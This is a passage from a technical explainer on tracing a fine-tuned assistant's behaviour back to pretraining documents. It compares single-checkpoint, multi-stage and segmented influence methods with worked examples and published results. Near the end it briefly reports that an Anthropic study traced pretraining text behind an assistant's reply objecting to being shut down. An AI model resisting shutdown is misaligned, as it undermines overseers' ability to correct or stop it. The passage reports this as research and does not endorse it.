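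$D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved from the final model's output. With $\varepsilon=0$, the minimum is at $\theta_F$ by construction, whether or not training converged. A small $\varepsilon$ moves the model toward fitting the document, while the other terms penalize changes to its other outputs and its parameters. In the one-parameter example without damping, the objective is $\tfrac12(w-8.78)^2 + \varepsilon\,\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and its minimum moves at a rate of exactly −7.78 per unit of $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$.

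The formula treats the pretraining document as if someone had added it to the fine-tuning data. If the developer had done that, giving the document a small weight throughout the 20 steps, the effect on $w$ would have been −5.20 per unit of weight, or −9 with fine-tuning to convergence. The estimate of −7.78 is reasonable for that experiment. It is useful to a developer who wants to know what would happen if they now trained the assistant on the document, but it doesn't measure what the document did during pretraining.

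Better numerical methods can't close the gap between influence estimates and retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues divided this gap into five parts. Three arise because the estimate measures something different from retraining: it starts from trained parameters instead of random ones, keeps the new parameters close to them, and excludes the effect of training for longer. The other two are approximation errors, one from replacing a curved response with a straight line and one from solving the equations inexactly. For most of the networks tested, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the first three. Anthropic's 2023 study of large language models interpreted its influence scores the same way.

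### When pretraining data has no influence

The single-stage formula works when the document remains in the training data until the end. Let $r_t$ be the influence of extra weight on a document after step $t$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. While the document is part of the training data, each full-batch step changes its influence to

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

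The first term reduces the document's existing influence, and the second adds new influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on the loss and the training run, the continuous-time version of this process converges to the ordinary influence function from any starting point. But during fine-tuning the document is no longer in the data, so the second term disappears and only the first remains.

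*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) describes the limiting case, in which pretraining data has no influence at all. If fine-tuning updates all parameters and its objective is strongly convex, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount, training to convergence reaches the same solution from any initialization. The base model supplies only the initialization, so the data it was trained on doesn't affect the result. In the one-parameter example, 200 fine-tuning steps instead of 20 would reduce the document's true influence to less than a billionth, while the single-checkpoint estimate would approach −9.

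This mathematical extreme does not describe language models, whose pretraining clearly affects the finished assistant. As Chen and colleagues point out, the fine-tuning loss of a deep network is usually far from convex, and training settles in a minimum near the base model. The speed of forgetting also depends on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. After the same 20 steps of size 0.1, 12% of an earlier influence remains in a direction with curvature 1, 82% in a direction with curvature 0.1, and 98% in a direction with curvature 0.01. Fine-tuning can therefore erase a document's effect on one behavior and leave its effect on another almost intact.

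One of Chen and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this. They pretrained a small image classifier on two categories of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other eight. When they tripled the number of fine-tuning examples and steps, the average size of the pretraining images' influence scores fell from 0.22 to 0.15. They calculated these scores with a formula that accounts for both stages, not by retraining the model, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more steps.

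### Working with only the final model

A researcher who downloads a finished model may know its training data but have no earlier checkpoints. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this researcher can't measure how much an example contributed to the model, and should instead measure how sensitive the finished model is to the example. The paper proposes further training as the standard for that measurement. Starting from the final parameters, the researcher trains one copy on the full dataset and another on the dataset without the example. Comparing the two copies cancels the changes that further training causes in both, and averaging over many random data orders reduces the noise.

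The common gradient-based methods approximate this procedure. A linear approximation of the loss around the final parameters gives gradient similarity. Including the curvature gives the influence function plus an extra term, which accounts for how further training on the full dataset would move the parameters. Earlier methods omit this term on the assumption that a nearly converged model would hardly move.

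The omitted term matters across stages because an assistant's parameters would change a lot if it resumed training on its pretraining corpus. In the one-parameter example, restoring the term changes the estimate from −7.78 to +1. This is the document's correct influence on the base model, but not the +0.12 that remains after fine-tuning. The effect measured by further training also depends on the number of steps. After one more step on the pretraining data, it is −0.78 per unit of extra weight on the document. It turns positive at the 34th step and eventually approaches +1. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is appropriate.

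Their experiments also give reason for caution within a single stage. They tested small networks on four datasets of tabular data, an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They left out each of 50 or 100 training examples in turn and repeated the further training with 100 random orders. Gradient similarity sometimes agreed well with the results at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never agreed as well as gradient similarity did at its best. No method agreed well on the image and text tasks. The BERT experiment removed only sentiment examples, so it did not test attribution to the pretraining text.

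### Tests against retraining

Bae, Lin and colleagues tested attribution to an earlier training stage. They trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In a second test, they trained an image classifier on cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then on art paintings. They measured the actual effect of the first-stage data by drawing 100 random halves of it and retraining through both stages 20 times for each half. They checked how well each attribution method predicted the order of the results on second-stage test images.

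Influence functions cannot represent the two stages, so the researchers gave them the combined data and the final checkpoint. A method that followed changes through both stages predicted the retraining results better, usually even when it used a single training run and the competing methods averaged over ten. On the rotated digits, the researchers also retrained the network without the images that each method ranked as most important for a correct classification. Removing the images chosen by the two-stage method caused more errors.

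Both stages in these tests used the same classification task with different image styles. Moving from web text to assistant conversations changes the data more, and often the objective too, so the results show that the problem exists but not how large it is for an assistant.

Bae, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of stopping early separately, in a single stage of training. They corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets and trained for only three passes over the data. Influence functions did worse than gradient similarity summed over several checkpoints, although they had done better on models trained for longer. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also notes that influence functions may perform poorly before convergence, and that differentiating through the whole training run avoids this problem.

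### When the shortcut is tolerable

Single-checkpoint attribution is most defensible for ranking pretraining documents against one another, provided that fine-tuning kept the output format and moved the parameters only a little. The ranking can be correct even when the values are wrong. In the table above, all three pretraining documents have the same curvature, so fine-tuning subtracts 8.78 from each estimate and leaves their order unchanged. Real documents differ in curvature, so their errors differ too, but the errors are smaller when the final model is closer to the base model.

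Bao and colleagues measured that distance between BLOOM-560m and BLOOMZ-560m, a version fine-tuned on many tasks, and between Pythia-2.8b and dolly-v2-3b, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. In both pairs, fine-tuning changed the weights by no more than 8% of their original overall size. Neither fine-tuned model went through preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so a longer pipeline could change the weights more. Bao and colleagues also found that single-stage and multi-stage influence functions performed similarly when the damping was large, because both then reduce to a comparison of gradients.

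The single-checkpoint estimate can be wrong even when fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short distance. If fine-tuning in the one-parameter example pulled toward 0.1 instead of 10, $w$ would end at 0.09. The estimate for the document at 1 would be +0.91, which has the correct sign but is much too large, because the true influence would still be +0.12. Forgetting depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the curvature, not on how far the parameters end up from where they started.

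Uneven forgetting can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the model has a second parameter that fine-tuning doesn't change, and the behavior is the sum of the two parameters. One document raises the first parameter of the base model by 2 per unit of weight, and another raises the second parameter by 1. After 20 fine-tuning steps, their true influences on the behavior are 0.24 and 1. Single-checkpoint attribution with the pretraining curvature still gives about 2 and 1, so it ranks the wrong document first even though fine-tuning barely moved the model.

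## How can influence be traced through fine-tuning back to pretraining data?

Single-checkpoint attribution misjudges a pretraining document because it takes the document's gradient at the final parameters and ignores how much of the document's effect fine-tuning erased. A multi-stage influence function takes the gradient at the base model instead, and then follows the resulting change through fine-tuning. Write $\theta_{pt}$ for the parameters of the base model and $\theta_{ft}$ for those of the fine-tuned model. By the chain rule, the influence of a document $z$ on a behavior $f$ is

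$$I_f(z) = \nabla f(\theta_{ft})^{\top}\;\frac{d\theta_{ft}}{d\theta_{pt}}\;\frac{d\theta_{pt}}{d\varepsilon}$$

The first factor describes how the behavior depends on the final parameters. The last factor is the ordinary influence on the base model, $-H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta_{pt})$, with the gradient and curvature taken at the end of pretraining. The middle factor is a matrix that converts a small change in the base model into a change in the fine-tuned model. In the one-parameter example, this matrix is the single number $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. For a language model, the exact matrix is far too large to compute, and the methods below differ mainly in how they approximate it.

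### When the pretrained layers stay frozen

Chen and colleagues first solve the case where fine-tuning leaves the pretrained layers unchanged and trains only new layers on top of them. They divide the parameters into three groups: $W$, the layers that both stages use; $U$, the layers that only pretraining uses, such as its output layer; and $\Theta$, the new layers for the fine-tuning task. Let $G(W,U)$ be the average pretraining loss, $F(W,\Theta)$ the average fine-tuning loss and $g(z)$ the pretraining loss on one document.

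Extra weight on the document first shifts the shared layers:

$$\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon} = -\left[H_G^{-1}\,\nabla g(z)\right]_W$$

The Hessian $H_G$ covers $W$ and $U$ together, because pretraining adjusted both, and the subscript keeps only the entries that belong to $W$.

The new layers then respond. Fine-tuning ends where the gradient of $F$ with respect to $\Theta$ is zero, and this must remain true after $W$ has shifted. With subscripts for second derivatives, that condition gives

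$$F_{\Theta\Theta}\,\frac{d\Theta}{d\varepsilon} + F_{\Theta W}\,\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\Theta}{d\varepsilon} = -F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}\,F_{\Theta W}\,\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon}$$

Adding the two effects on the behavior gives the full influence:

$$I_f(z) = \left(\nabla_W f^{\top} - \nabla_\Theta f^{\top}\,F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}\,F_{\Theta W}\right)\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon}$$

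The two effects can cancel. Suppose the shared layers produce a feature $w = 2$ for every fine-tuning input, one new layer multiplies it by $\theta$, and the target output is 6, so fine-tuning gives $\theta = 3$. Extra weight on a document raises $w$ by 0.01. With $\theta$ fixed, the output would rise by $3 \times 0.01 = 0.03$. But the curvature in $\theta$ is $w^2 = 4$ and the mixed derivative is $\theta w = 6$, so fine-tuning on the new feature lowers $\theta$ by $\tfrac{6}{4}\times 0.01 = 0.015$, which reduces the output by $2 \times 0.015 = 0.03$. The document therefore changes the representation but not the behavior on these inputs. For a test input whose feature stays at 2, only the second effect remains, and the output falls by 0.03.

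Chen and colleagues avoid building the Hessians by using conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only Hessian-vector products. The method requires positive curvature in every direction, which an unconverged network may lack, so they solve an equivalent problem with the squared Hessian and add damping when the solution is unstable. The calculation starts from the test example and works backwards through both stages to produce a single vector. A pretraining example's score is the dot product of this vector with the example's gradient. Most of the computation therefore happens once per test example, however many pretraining examples there are.

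### A penalty on distance from the base model

Assistants usually go through fine-tuning that updates all the pretrained layers. The base model then supplies only the starting point, and a formula built on the minimum of the fine-tuning loss has no place for a starting point. Chen and colleagues get around this by pretending that fine-tuning also penalized distance from the base model. For a model without new layers, the assumed objective is

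$$\theta_{ft} = \arg\min_\theta\; F(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_{pt}\rVert^2$$

The penalty is a modeling device, which the developer does not need to have used in training. Its justification is the tendency, noted earlier, of deep networks to settle near the base model. At the minimum of this objective,

$$\nabla F(\theta_{ft}) + \alpha\,(\theta_{ft} - \theta_{pt}) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\theta_{pt}$ gives the missing middle factor:

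$$\frac{d\theta_{ft}}{d\theta_{pt}} = \alpha\,(H_{ft} + \alpha I)^{-1}$$

The influence of a pretraining document is then

$$I_f(z) = -\,\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_{ft})^{\top}\,(H_{ft} + \alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_{pt})$$

In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, a fraction $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$ of the document's earlier effect remains. The effect shrinks most where the curvature is high, as it does in actual fine-tuning.

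With $\alpha$ at about 0.138, the formula gives the true value in the one-parameter example, since $0.138/1.138 = 0.12$. The penalized loss has its minimum at $10/1.138 = 8.78$, where the 20 fine-tuning steps ended, so stopping early had the same effect on the parameter as a penalty of that strength. The same $\alpha$ corrects the reversed ranking in the two-parameter version, giving estimates of 0.24 and 1, which match the true influences.

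We could set $\alpha$ to 0.138 only because we already knew how much of the document's influence survives. Chen and colleagues set their penalty weight to 0.01, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.02$ here because they write the penalty without the factor $\tfrac12$. In the one-parameter example, that value would leave 2% of the document's influence instead of 12%. The derivation doesn't show how to calculate $\alpha$ from the learning rate or the number of steps, although both affect how much influence survives.

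### How the scores compared with retraining

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on small image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, pretraining taught the network to separate birds from frogs, and fine-tuning used 5,000 photographs from the other eight categories. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, pretraining used the digits 0 to 3 and fine-tuning used 5,000 images of the other six. The researchers removed one pretraining image at a time, repeated both stages, and compared the change in test loss with the predicted change.

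| Experiment | Shared layers during fine-tuning | Correlation with measured change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen | 0.62 |
| MNIST | Frozen | 0.47 |
| MNIST, with every Hessian replaced by the identity matrix | Frozen | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Updated | 0.40 |

The MNIST comparison is the best evidence that the curvature terms are worth the extra computation. The CIFAR-10 experiment with updated layers is closest to how developers train assistants, but it has the weakest result of the three full versions. A correlation of 0.40 means the scores account for 16% of the variation in the measured changes.

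When Chen and colleagues "retrained" a network after removing an image, they continued from the trained weights instead of starting again from random parameters. They trained for 100 more steps per stage on MNIST and for thousands on CIFAR-10. This resembles the further-training experiment that Wei and colleagues propose for finished models. A network trained from scratch without the image might have reached a different minimum, which Chen and colleagues' experiment could not detect.

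In a more practical test, the researchers removed the 10% of CIFAR-10 pretraining images scored as most harmful. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task rose from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. The 0.21-point gain is in the expected direction, but it could easily come from chance differences between runs.

Pretraining images had larger influence scores when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks were alike. Chen and colleagues took a network pretrained to distinguish birds from frogs and fine-tuned one copy on the same task and another on distinguishing automobiles from deer, with the shared layers frozen in both. The average size of the scores was 0.055 for the matching task and 0.025 for the other.

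The scores also shrank, as expected, when fine-tuning had three times as many examples and steps. But the formula does not include the number of steps, and $\alpha$ had the same value in both cases, so the smaller scores come from different gradients and curvature at the new solution. If longer training had erased more of the influence without changing the gradients or curvature, the scores would not have reflected this.

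Their one language experiment used ELMo, a text encoder with 93.6 million parameters, pretrained on 30 million sentences of news. A classifier on top of the frozen encoder judged the sentiment of tweets about a Republican presidential debate. For a tweet about Jeb Bush's tax cuts in Florida, the highest-scoring of 1,000 sampled pretraining sentences was about Gordon Brown and the transfer of security control in five provinces. Both mention a politician, but it is hard to see why one would affect the other, and the researchers did not test the effect by removing the sentence. Each sentence took 0.94 seconds to score, so scoring all 30 million on one machine would take almost a year.

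### Extending the method to language models

Bao and colleagues made the penalty version affordable for models of up to 3 billion parameters. They replace both Hessians with damped Gauss-Newton matrices and approximate each of them with EK-FAC. One set of EK-FAC matrices describes the base model on pretraining text, and the other describes the fine-tuned model on fine-tuning examples. A score is then the dot product of two vectors:

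$$\left[(G_{ft}+\lambda_{ft}I)^{-1}\,\nabla m(\theta_{ft})\right]^{\top}\left[(G_{pt}+\lambda_{pt}I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_{pt})\right]$$

Here $m$ is the loss on the fine-tuned model's answer. The left vector depends only on the question and answer, and the right one only on the document.

The EK-FAC matrices take up three times the space of the weights they describe for a square attention matrix, and 5.25 times for the larger feed-forward matrices. A researcher can compute them once and reuse them for every later question. Bao and colleagues exclude the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization layers. Excluding the output layer also lets the method work when fine-tuning has replaced that layer.

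They first checked EK-FAC by itself, on a model with about 1.6 million parameters trained in a single stage on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. For ten test passages with 500 candidate texts each, EK-FAC had a rank correlation of 0.61 with a conjugate-gradient solution, compared with 0.22 for plain gradient similarity. After 70 minutes of preparation, EK-FAC took 3.6 seconds per passage, while conjugate gradients took 15 minutes. Because the reference was another influence estimate, the comparison tests how accurately EK-FAC solves the equations, but not whether their solution predicts the results of retraining.

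Computing a gradient for every pretraining document would still take as much compute as another pass of training. Bao and colleagues therefore convert the documents and the question into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compute influence only for the question's nearest neighbors. Unlike Anthropic's earlier filter, which matched keywords, this one can also find paraphrases. But it excludes documents on other subjects, however much they influenced the answer. It therefore works better for questions about facts than for questions about tone, honesty or method, where a relevant document may share no topic with the prompt.

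### Why the penalty weight matters for comparing stages

Bao and colleagues derive their formula with a factor $\alpha$ in the appendix but omit it from the formula they present, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of documents. The presented formula also has no minus sign, and $m$ is a loss, so a positive score marks a document that makes the answer more likely.

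Dropping the factor does no harm when ranking pretraining documents against one another, but it prevents comparing them with fine-tuning examples. In the one-parameter example, the true influence of the fine-tuning example at 11 is 29 times that of the pretraining document at 1. Under the penalized objective, the fine-tuning example's influence is $(11-8.78)/(1+\alpha)$ and the document's is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The table shows the resulting ratio for different treatments of $\alpha$.

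| Treatment of $\alpha$ | Fine-tuning example's influence relative to the document's |
|---|---|
| True influence | 29 |
| Factor omitted, any $\alpha$ | 2.2 |
| Factor kept, $\alpha = 0.138$ | 16 |
| Factor kept, $\alpha = 0.0001$ | 22,000 |

Even when $\alpha$ is set to give the document's influence exactly, the ratio is off by almost half, because the penalized objective underestimates the fine-tuning example's effect. Dividing credit between stages therefore requires restoring the factor, but that is not enough. To get removal effects, a developer would also have to divide each score by the number of examples in its stage.

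The last row of the table matters because Bao and colleagues use very small values. They merge $\alpha$ into the damping $\lambda_{ft}$, which they set to at most $10^{-4}$. They justify the penalty by the small weight change, at most 8%, that the previous section reported for two models. At $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the penalty would have added 0.0184 to the fine-tuning loss of BLOOMZ-560m, which ended at 1.6132, and 0.0047 to that of dolly-v2-3b, which ended at 0.8209. The assumed objective is therefore close to the real one. But a penalty this small is easy to add because it hardly constrains the parameters, and its small effect on the loss does not establish that it passes on the right share of influence.

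The damping can also alter rankings. Over the 20 steps of the one-parameter example, a direction with fine-tuning curvature 0.01 keeps 8 times as much influence as a direction with curvature 1. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the formula gives the first direction 99 times as much influence as the second. A document that acted mainly through low-curvature directions would then rank too high.

### Finding a fact's source

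To test the method on a language model, BLOOMZ-560m, Bao and colleagues built a benchmark from sentences that state known facts. Given a question such as where a person was born, each attribution method had to rank the sentences that contain the answer above the others. The candidates for each question were the correct sentences, the top 100 from a keyword search, 100 random sentences with the same answer, and 100 other random sentences. The influence scores measured how each sentence affected the model's loss on the correct answer.

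The first measure of success was mean reciprocal rank, which scores each question 1 if the first correct sentence is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores. The second was the share of correct sentences among the top ten. With damping of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$, the multi-stage function did better on both measures than the single-stage function, keyword search and similarity of internal activity, though even the best result was far from perfect retrieval. With damping of $10^{-4}$, its advantage over the single-stage function nearly disappeared, for the reason given earlier.

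The improvement at low damping is evidence that the base model's gradients and curvature contain useful information that the final checkpoint lacks. But the benchmark doesn't test whether removing a sentence and retraining would change the model's answer. Deleting the sentence that states a fact may change nothing if other pages state it too, and a sentence that doesn't state the fact could still have helped, for example by teaching the model how birthplaces usually appear in text. Keyword search can score well on this benchmark without using the model. The sentences also came from a separate collection that stood in for BLOOM's pretraining data. Bao and colleagues confirmed that the English Wikipedia text in BLOOM's corpus covers 96.81% of the answers, but this figure refers to the people, places and things named, not the particular sentences.

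The researchers also measured how often each model had the right answer among its top three guesses. When they gave the models sentences with the answer missing, the rate was 25.5% for the base model and 26.3% for BLOOMZ. When they asked direct questions, the rates were 5.1% and 45.9%. Fine-tuning apparently added little factual knowledge but greatly improved the model's ability to use its existing knowledge to answer questions. A list of influential pretraining sentences cannot reveal this improvement, because the answer also depends on the fine-tuning data, which the list leaves out.

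The researchers also applied the method to dolly-v2-3b, a 3-billion-parameter instruction-following model. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score was about fortune cookies, but it contradicts that answer. It says that they are not a tradition in China and most likely derive from cookies made by Japanese immigrants to the United States.

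There are at least two explanations. The article also mentions Chinese restaurants, and repeated exposure to "fortune cookie" close to "Chinese" may have made the wrong answer more likely. Or, because the nearest-neighbor filter had already selected articles on the subject, an article about fortune cookies would probably have come first under almost any scoring rule. Removing the article and repeating both stages could distinguish the two. Bao and colleagues present the case as a way to check whether a model's answer has a reliable basis, and for that purpose finding the right article is useful whether or not it influenced the answer.

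### Carrying influence through segments of training

SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation) is the two-stage method that outperformed influence functions in the previous section's retraining tests. Bae, Lin and colleagues derive it from unrolling, which multiplies the factors $I - \eta_k H_k$ from that section over all later training steps. Unrolling is exact to first order but requires the parameters from every step.

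SOURCE divides the run into segments and treats the curvature, the gradients and the learning rate as constant within each one. A segment can be a whole training stage. If segment 2 has average learning rate $\bar\eta_2$, $K_2$ steps and average curvature $\bar H_2$, it multiplies any influence that it inherits by

$$\bar S_2 = \exp(-\bar\eta_2 K_2 \bar H_2)$$

This matrix replaces the penalty method's $\alpha(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}$. With two stages, a first-stage document's influence on the final parameters is $-\bar S_2\,\bar r_1$, where $\bar r_1$ is the first-stage counterpart of $H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell$ in the influence function. With a third stage, it becomes $-\bar S_3\,\bar S_2\,\bar r_1$. Pretraining, SFT and preference tuning can therefore each have their own curvature, and midtraining can be a separate segment.

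The surviving share of influence now depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which a developer knows, so the developer doesn't have to guess $\alpha$. In the one-parameter example, SOURCE gives $e^{-0.1\times 20} = 0.135$, close to the true 0.12. With a tenth of the learning rate, it would give $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$, which matches the true value. The next table compares the methods in directions with different fine-tuning curvature, using the same 20 steps and learning rate of 0.1.

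| Curvature of the fine-tuning loss | Share of influence that survives | Penalty method, $\alpha = 0.138$ | SOURCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0001% | 2.7% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 58% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 93% | 98% |

No single $\alpha$ fits every row. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 corrects the last two rows but leaves 33% in the direction with curvature 1. This example favors SOURCE, however, because its curvature is constant throughout fine-tuning, as the method assumes.

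The method requires intermediate checkpoints and more computation than an ordinary influence function. Bae, Lin and colleagues typically used six checkpoints from one run, which takes six times as much computation. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and runs the calculation once per segment. Because the method needs intermediate checkpoints, outsiders can use it only on models such as Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from every stage.

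### Evidence for segmented unrolling

Bae, Lin and colleagues used one segment per stage in their two-stage retraining tests. Retraining is a much stronger check than retrieving the source of a fact, but none of those tests used a language model. The largest model in the study was GPT-2 with 120 million parameters, and the researchers did not use it to test attribution across a stage boundary. Bao and colleagues wanted to compare their method with SOURCE, but its implementation was unavailable. Their experiments therefore do not show which method works better on a language model.

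EK-FAC solves the curvature equations only approximately. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* later introduced ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC solution and refines it over a few hundred iterations. The study trained models on random halves of a dataset and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, called the linear datamodeling score. ASTRA improved this score for both influence functions and SOURCE in most settings. For a convolutional image classifier, the linear datamodeling score was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA when influence-function scores were averaged over several training runs.

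None of these tests removed data from one stage and measured the effect after another. The study fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 1,000 times to measure the true effects, but only the fine-tuning text varied between runs. It also found that discarding the directions of low curvature made the estimates clearly worse, which may matter for pretraining data. Earlier influence best survives fine-tuning in those same directions, so a crude solution may harm attribution across stages more than attribution within one.

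The assumption that gradients are constant within a segment is least convincing for pretraining. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one example's influence on another can peak and even change sign as a network moves from one phase of learning to the next. They observed this in a small model that learned a hierarchy of concepts, and then in language models at the level of individual tokens. If pretraining is treated as one long segment, SOURCE averages over such phases and gives a document the same score whether the model trained on it early or late. Using more segments reduces the problem but requires more computation.

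Following every training step exactly would remove the assumption, but it causes other problems on long runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC, an unrolling method that differentiates through the actual steps of a run, to a model with 86 million parameters. Over the full run, the numbers in the calculation grew too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their size let the calculation finish, but the linear datamodeling score was only 0.17 to 0.22. The method's rankings of blocks of training data also did not transfer to runs with other random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. SOURCE avoids such growth partly because it uses the Gauss-Newton curvature, which is never negative, so $\exp(-\bar\eta K\bar H)$ can only shrink an inherited influence. If fine-tuning amplifies an effect of pretraining, this version of SOURCE therefore cannot represent it as growth in the parameter change.

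All these methods also treat the fine-tuning data as fixed, so they miss any effect that pretraining data has by shaping model-written fine-tuning text. This omission matters more in reinforcement learning, because a model already influenced by its pretraining data writes the responses it trains on.

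## Which pretraining documents are linked to an assistant's reasoning and self-descriptions?

Bao and colleagues applied a multi-stage influence function to models of up to 3 billion parameters. Two earlier studies had used simpler estimates on much larger models. Anthropic's 2023 study looked for pretraining text that made its assistant's replies more likely, including a reply in which the assistant objected to being shut down. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) did the same for answers to factual and mathematical questions. Both studies found plausible sources in the pretraining data, but neither searched the fine-tuning data, so they can't show that pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning.

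### Which checkpoint did what

Both studies applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward layers. They divided the pretraining text into passages of 512 tokens, called sequences or documents. They differ in where they took the gradients.

| | Anthropic | Ruis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the assistant replies | A fine-tuned assistant, larger than any model analyzed | SFT versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters |
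| Checkpoint for the reply's gradient | Pretrained models with 0.81, 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters | The same SFT versions |
| Checkpoint for the documents' gradients and the curvature | The same pretrained models | The base models |
| Data searched | At least 10 million pretraining passages, plus passages selected by keyword | 5 million pretraining passages |
| Fine-tuning examples searched | None | None |

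Anthropic calculates its scores on the pretrained model, which avoids the error of taking a pretraining document's gradient at a fine-tuned checkpoint. But the scores only measure which text makes the pretrained model more likely to produce a reply that another model wrote. Anthropic interprets them as showing how a response entered the model's "initial repertoire" for fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gives that response instead of another.

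The calculation by Ruis and colleagues does cross the boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning. It replaces the middle factor in the previous section's three-factor formula with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that fine-tuning fully preserved every effect of pretraining. In the one-parameter example, this would give the document at 1 an influence of +1, which has the right sign but is about eight times the true value of 0.12. The ranking of documents can also be wrong, because fine-tuning erases more of pretraining's effect in directions where the fine-tuning loss curves steeply. SFT data often contains a lot of mathematics, as Olmo 3's does, so the error could well be larger for the mathematical questions than for the factual ones.

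### Where the answers appeared

Ruis and colleagues gave each model 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 mathematical questions of types that it solved at least 80% of the time. Both models had the same questions about the slope of a line through two points. The 7B model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B model also solved linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. Both models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores measured each document's effect on the probability of the whole response.

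The researchers drew six passages from every pretraining batch, about 2.5 billion tokens, so that the sample would resemble the full corpus. For each question, they searched the 500 most influential passages for the answer using keywords and a larger Cohere model, and checked the hits by hand. For mathematical questions, they also counted the answer as found if several passages together contained every step.

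| | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35B model | 30% | 0% |

According to the paper, the 7.4% figure corresponds to two questions, but two out of 40 would be 5%. The 35B model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower rate.

For the question about the world's tallest mountain, the passages at ranks 1, 4, 6 and 7 contained the answer. The passage at rank 1 is a request to write general trivia questions, followed by a numbered list of questions and answers. It reads like an example from an instruction dataset, although it came from the pretraining corpus. Some of what this study attributes to pretraining may therefore come from the kind of data that other developers reserve for fine-tuning.

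An answer can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample, so Ruis and colleagues also searched a random part of the 5 million passages. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in passages outside the top 500. One such passage contains 5 + 4 = 9, a step in one of the questions, and ranks 2,140th for that question. This is good evidence that the 7B model's arithmetic did not depend mainly on passages that state the result. The evidence is weaker for slopes and linear equations because the search found answers to only three steps outside the top passages, so the sample may have contained few of the answers.

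### The same documents for the same procedure

The main evidence for the claim in the paper's title comes from comparing questions. If a model solves slope problems with a general method, a passage that helps with one slope problem should help with others. Ruis and colleagues correlated the influence scores of all 5 million passages for every pair of questions. The average correlation was 0.32 for the 7B model's slope questions and 0.06 for its factual questions.

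Questions of the same type also look alike, which could by itself make their scores correlate. The researchers therefore wrote control questions that resemble the originals but contain their own answers, such as one that gives a line's slope as −22 and then asks for the slope. The 7B model's scores for this question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with its scores for the real slope questions. They also found each question type's highest correlation with a comparison question outside that type, and counted how many pairs of questions within the type exceeded it.

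| Type of question | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Factual | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Factual | 35B | 0 of 780 |

The result is strong for slopes, moderate for arithmetic and weak for linear equations. Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities can explain most of the correlation between linear equations.

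Formatting also contributes to the other correlations. Two slope answers from the 35B model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two from the 7B model with the same formula and result but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. The two factual questions with the highest correlation, 0.63, were about the symbol for gold and the larva of a housefly. Their only similarity is a short answer that ends with a term in quotation marks. Fine-tuning strongly affects how an assistant lays out an answer, so scores for the whole response partly measure which pretraining text resembles that layout.

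The top-ranked passages do show procedures, though. For all 20 slope questions, the 35B model's top 100 included passages that calculate a slope in code or with an equation, and the 7B model's top 100 did for 16. One is a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line through two points, and another is a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. A worksheet on the order of operations appeared in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

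### How concentrated the influence is

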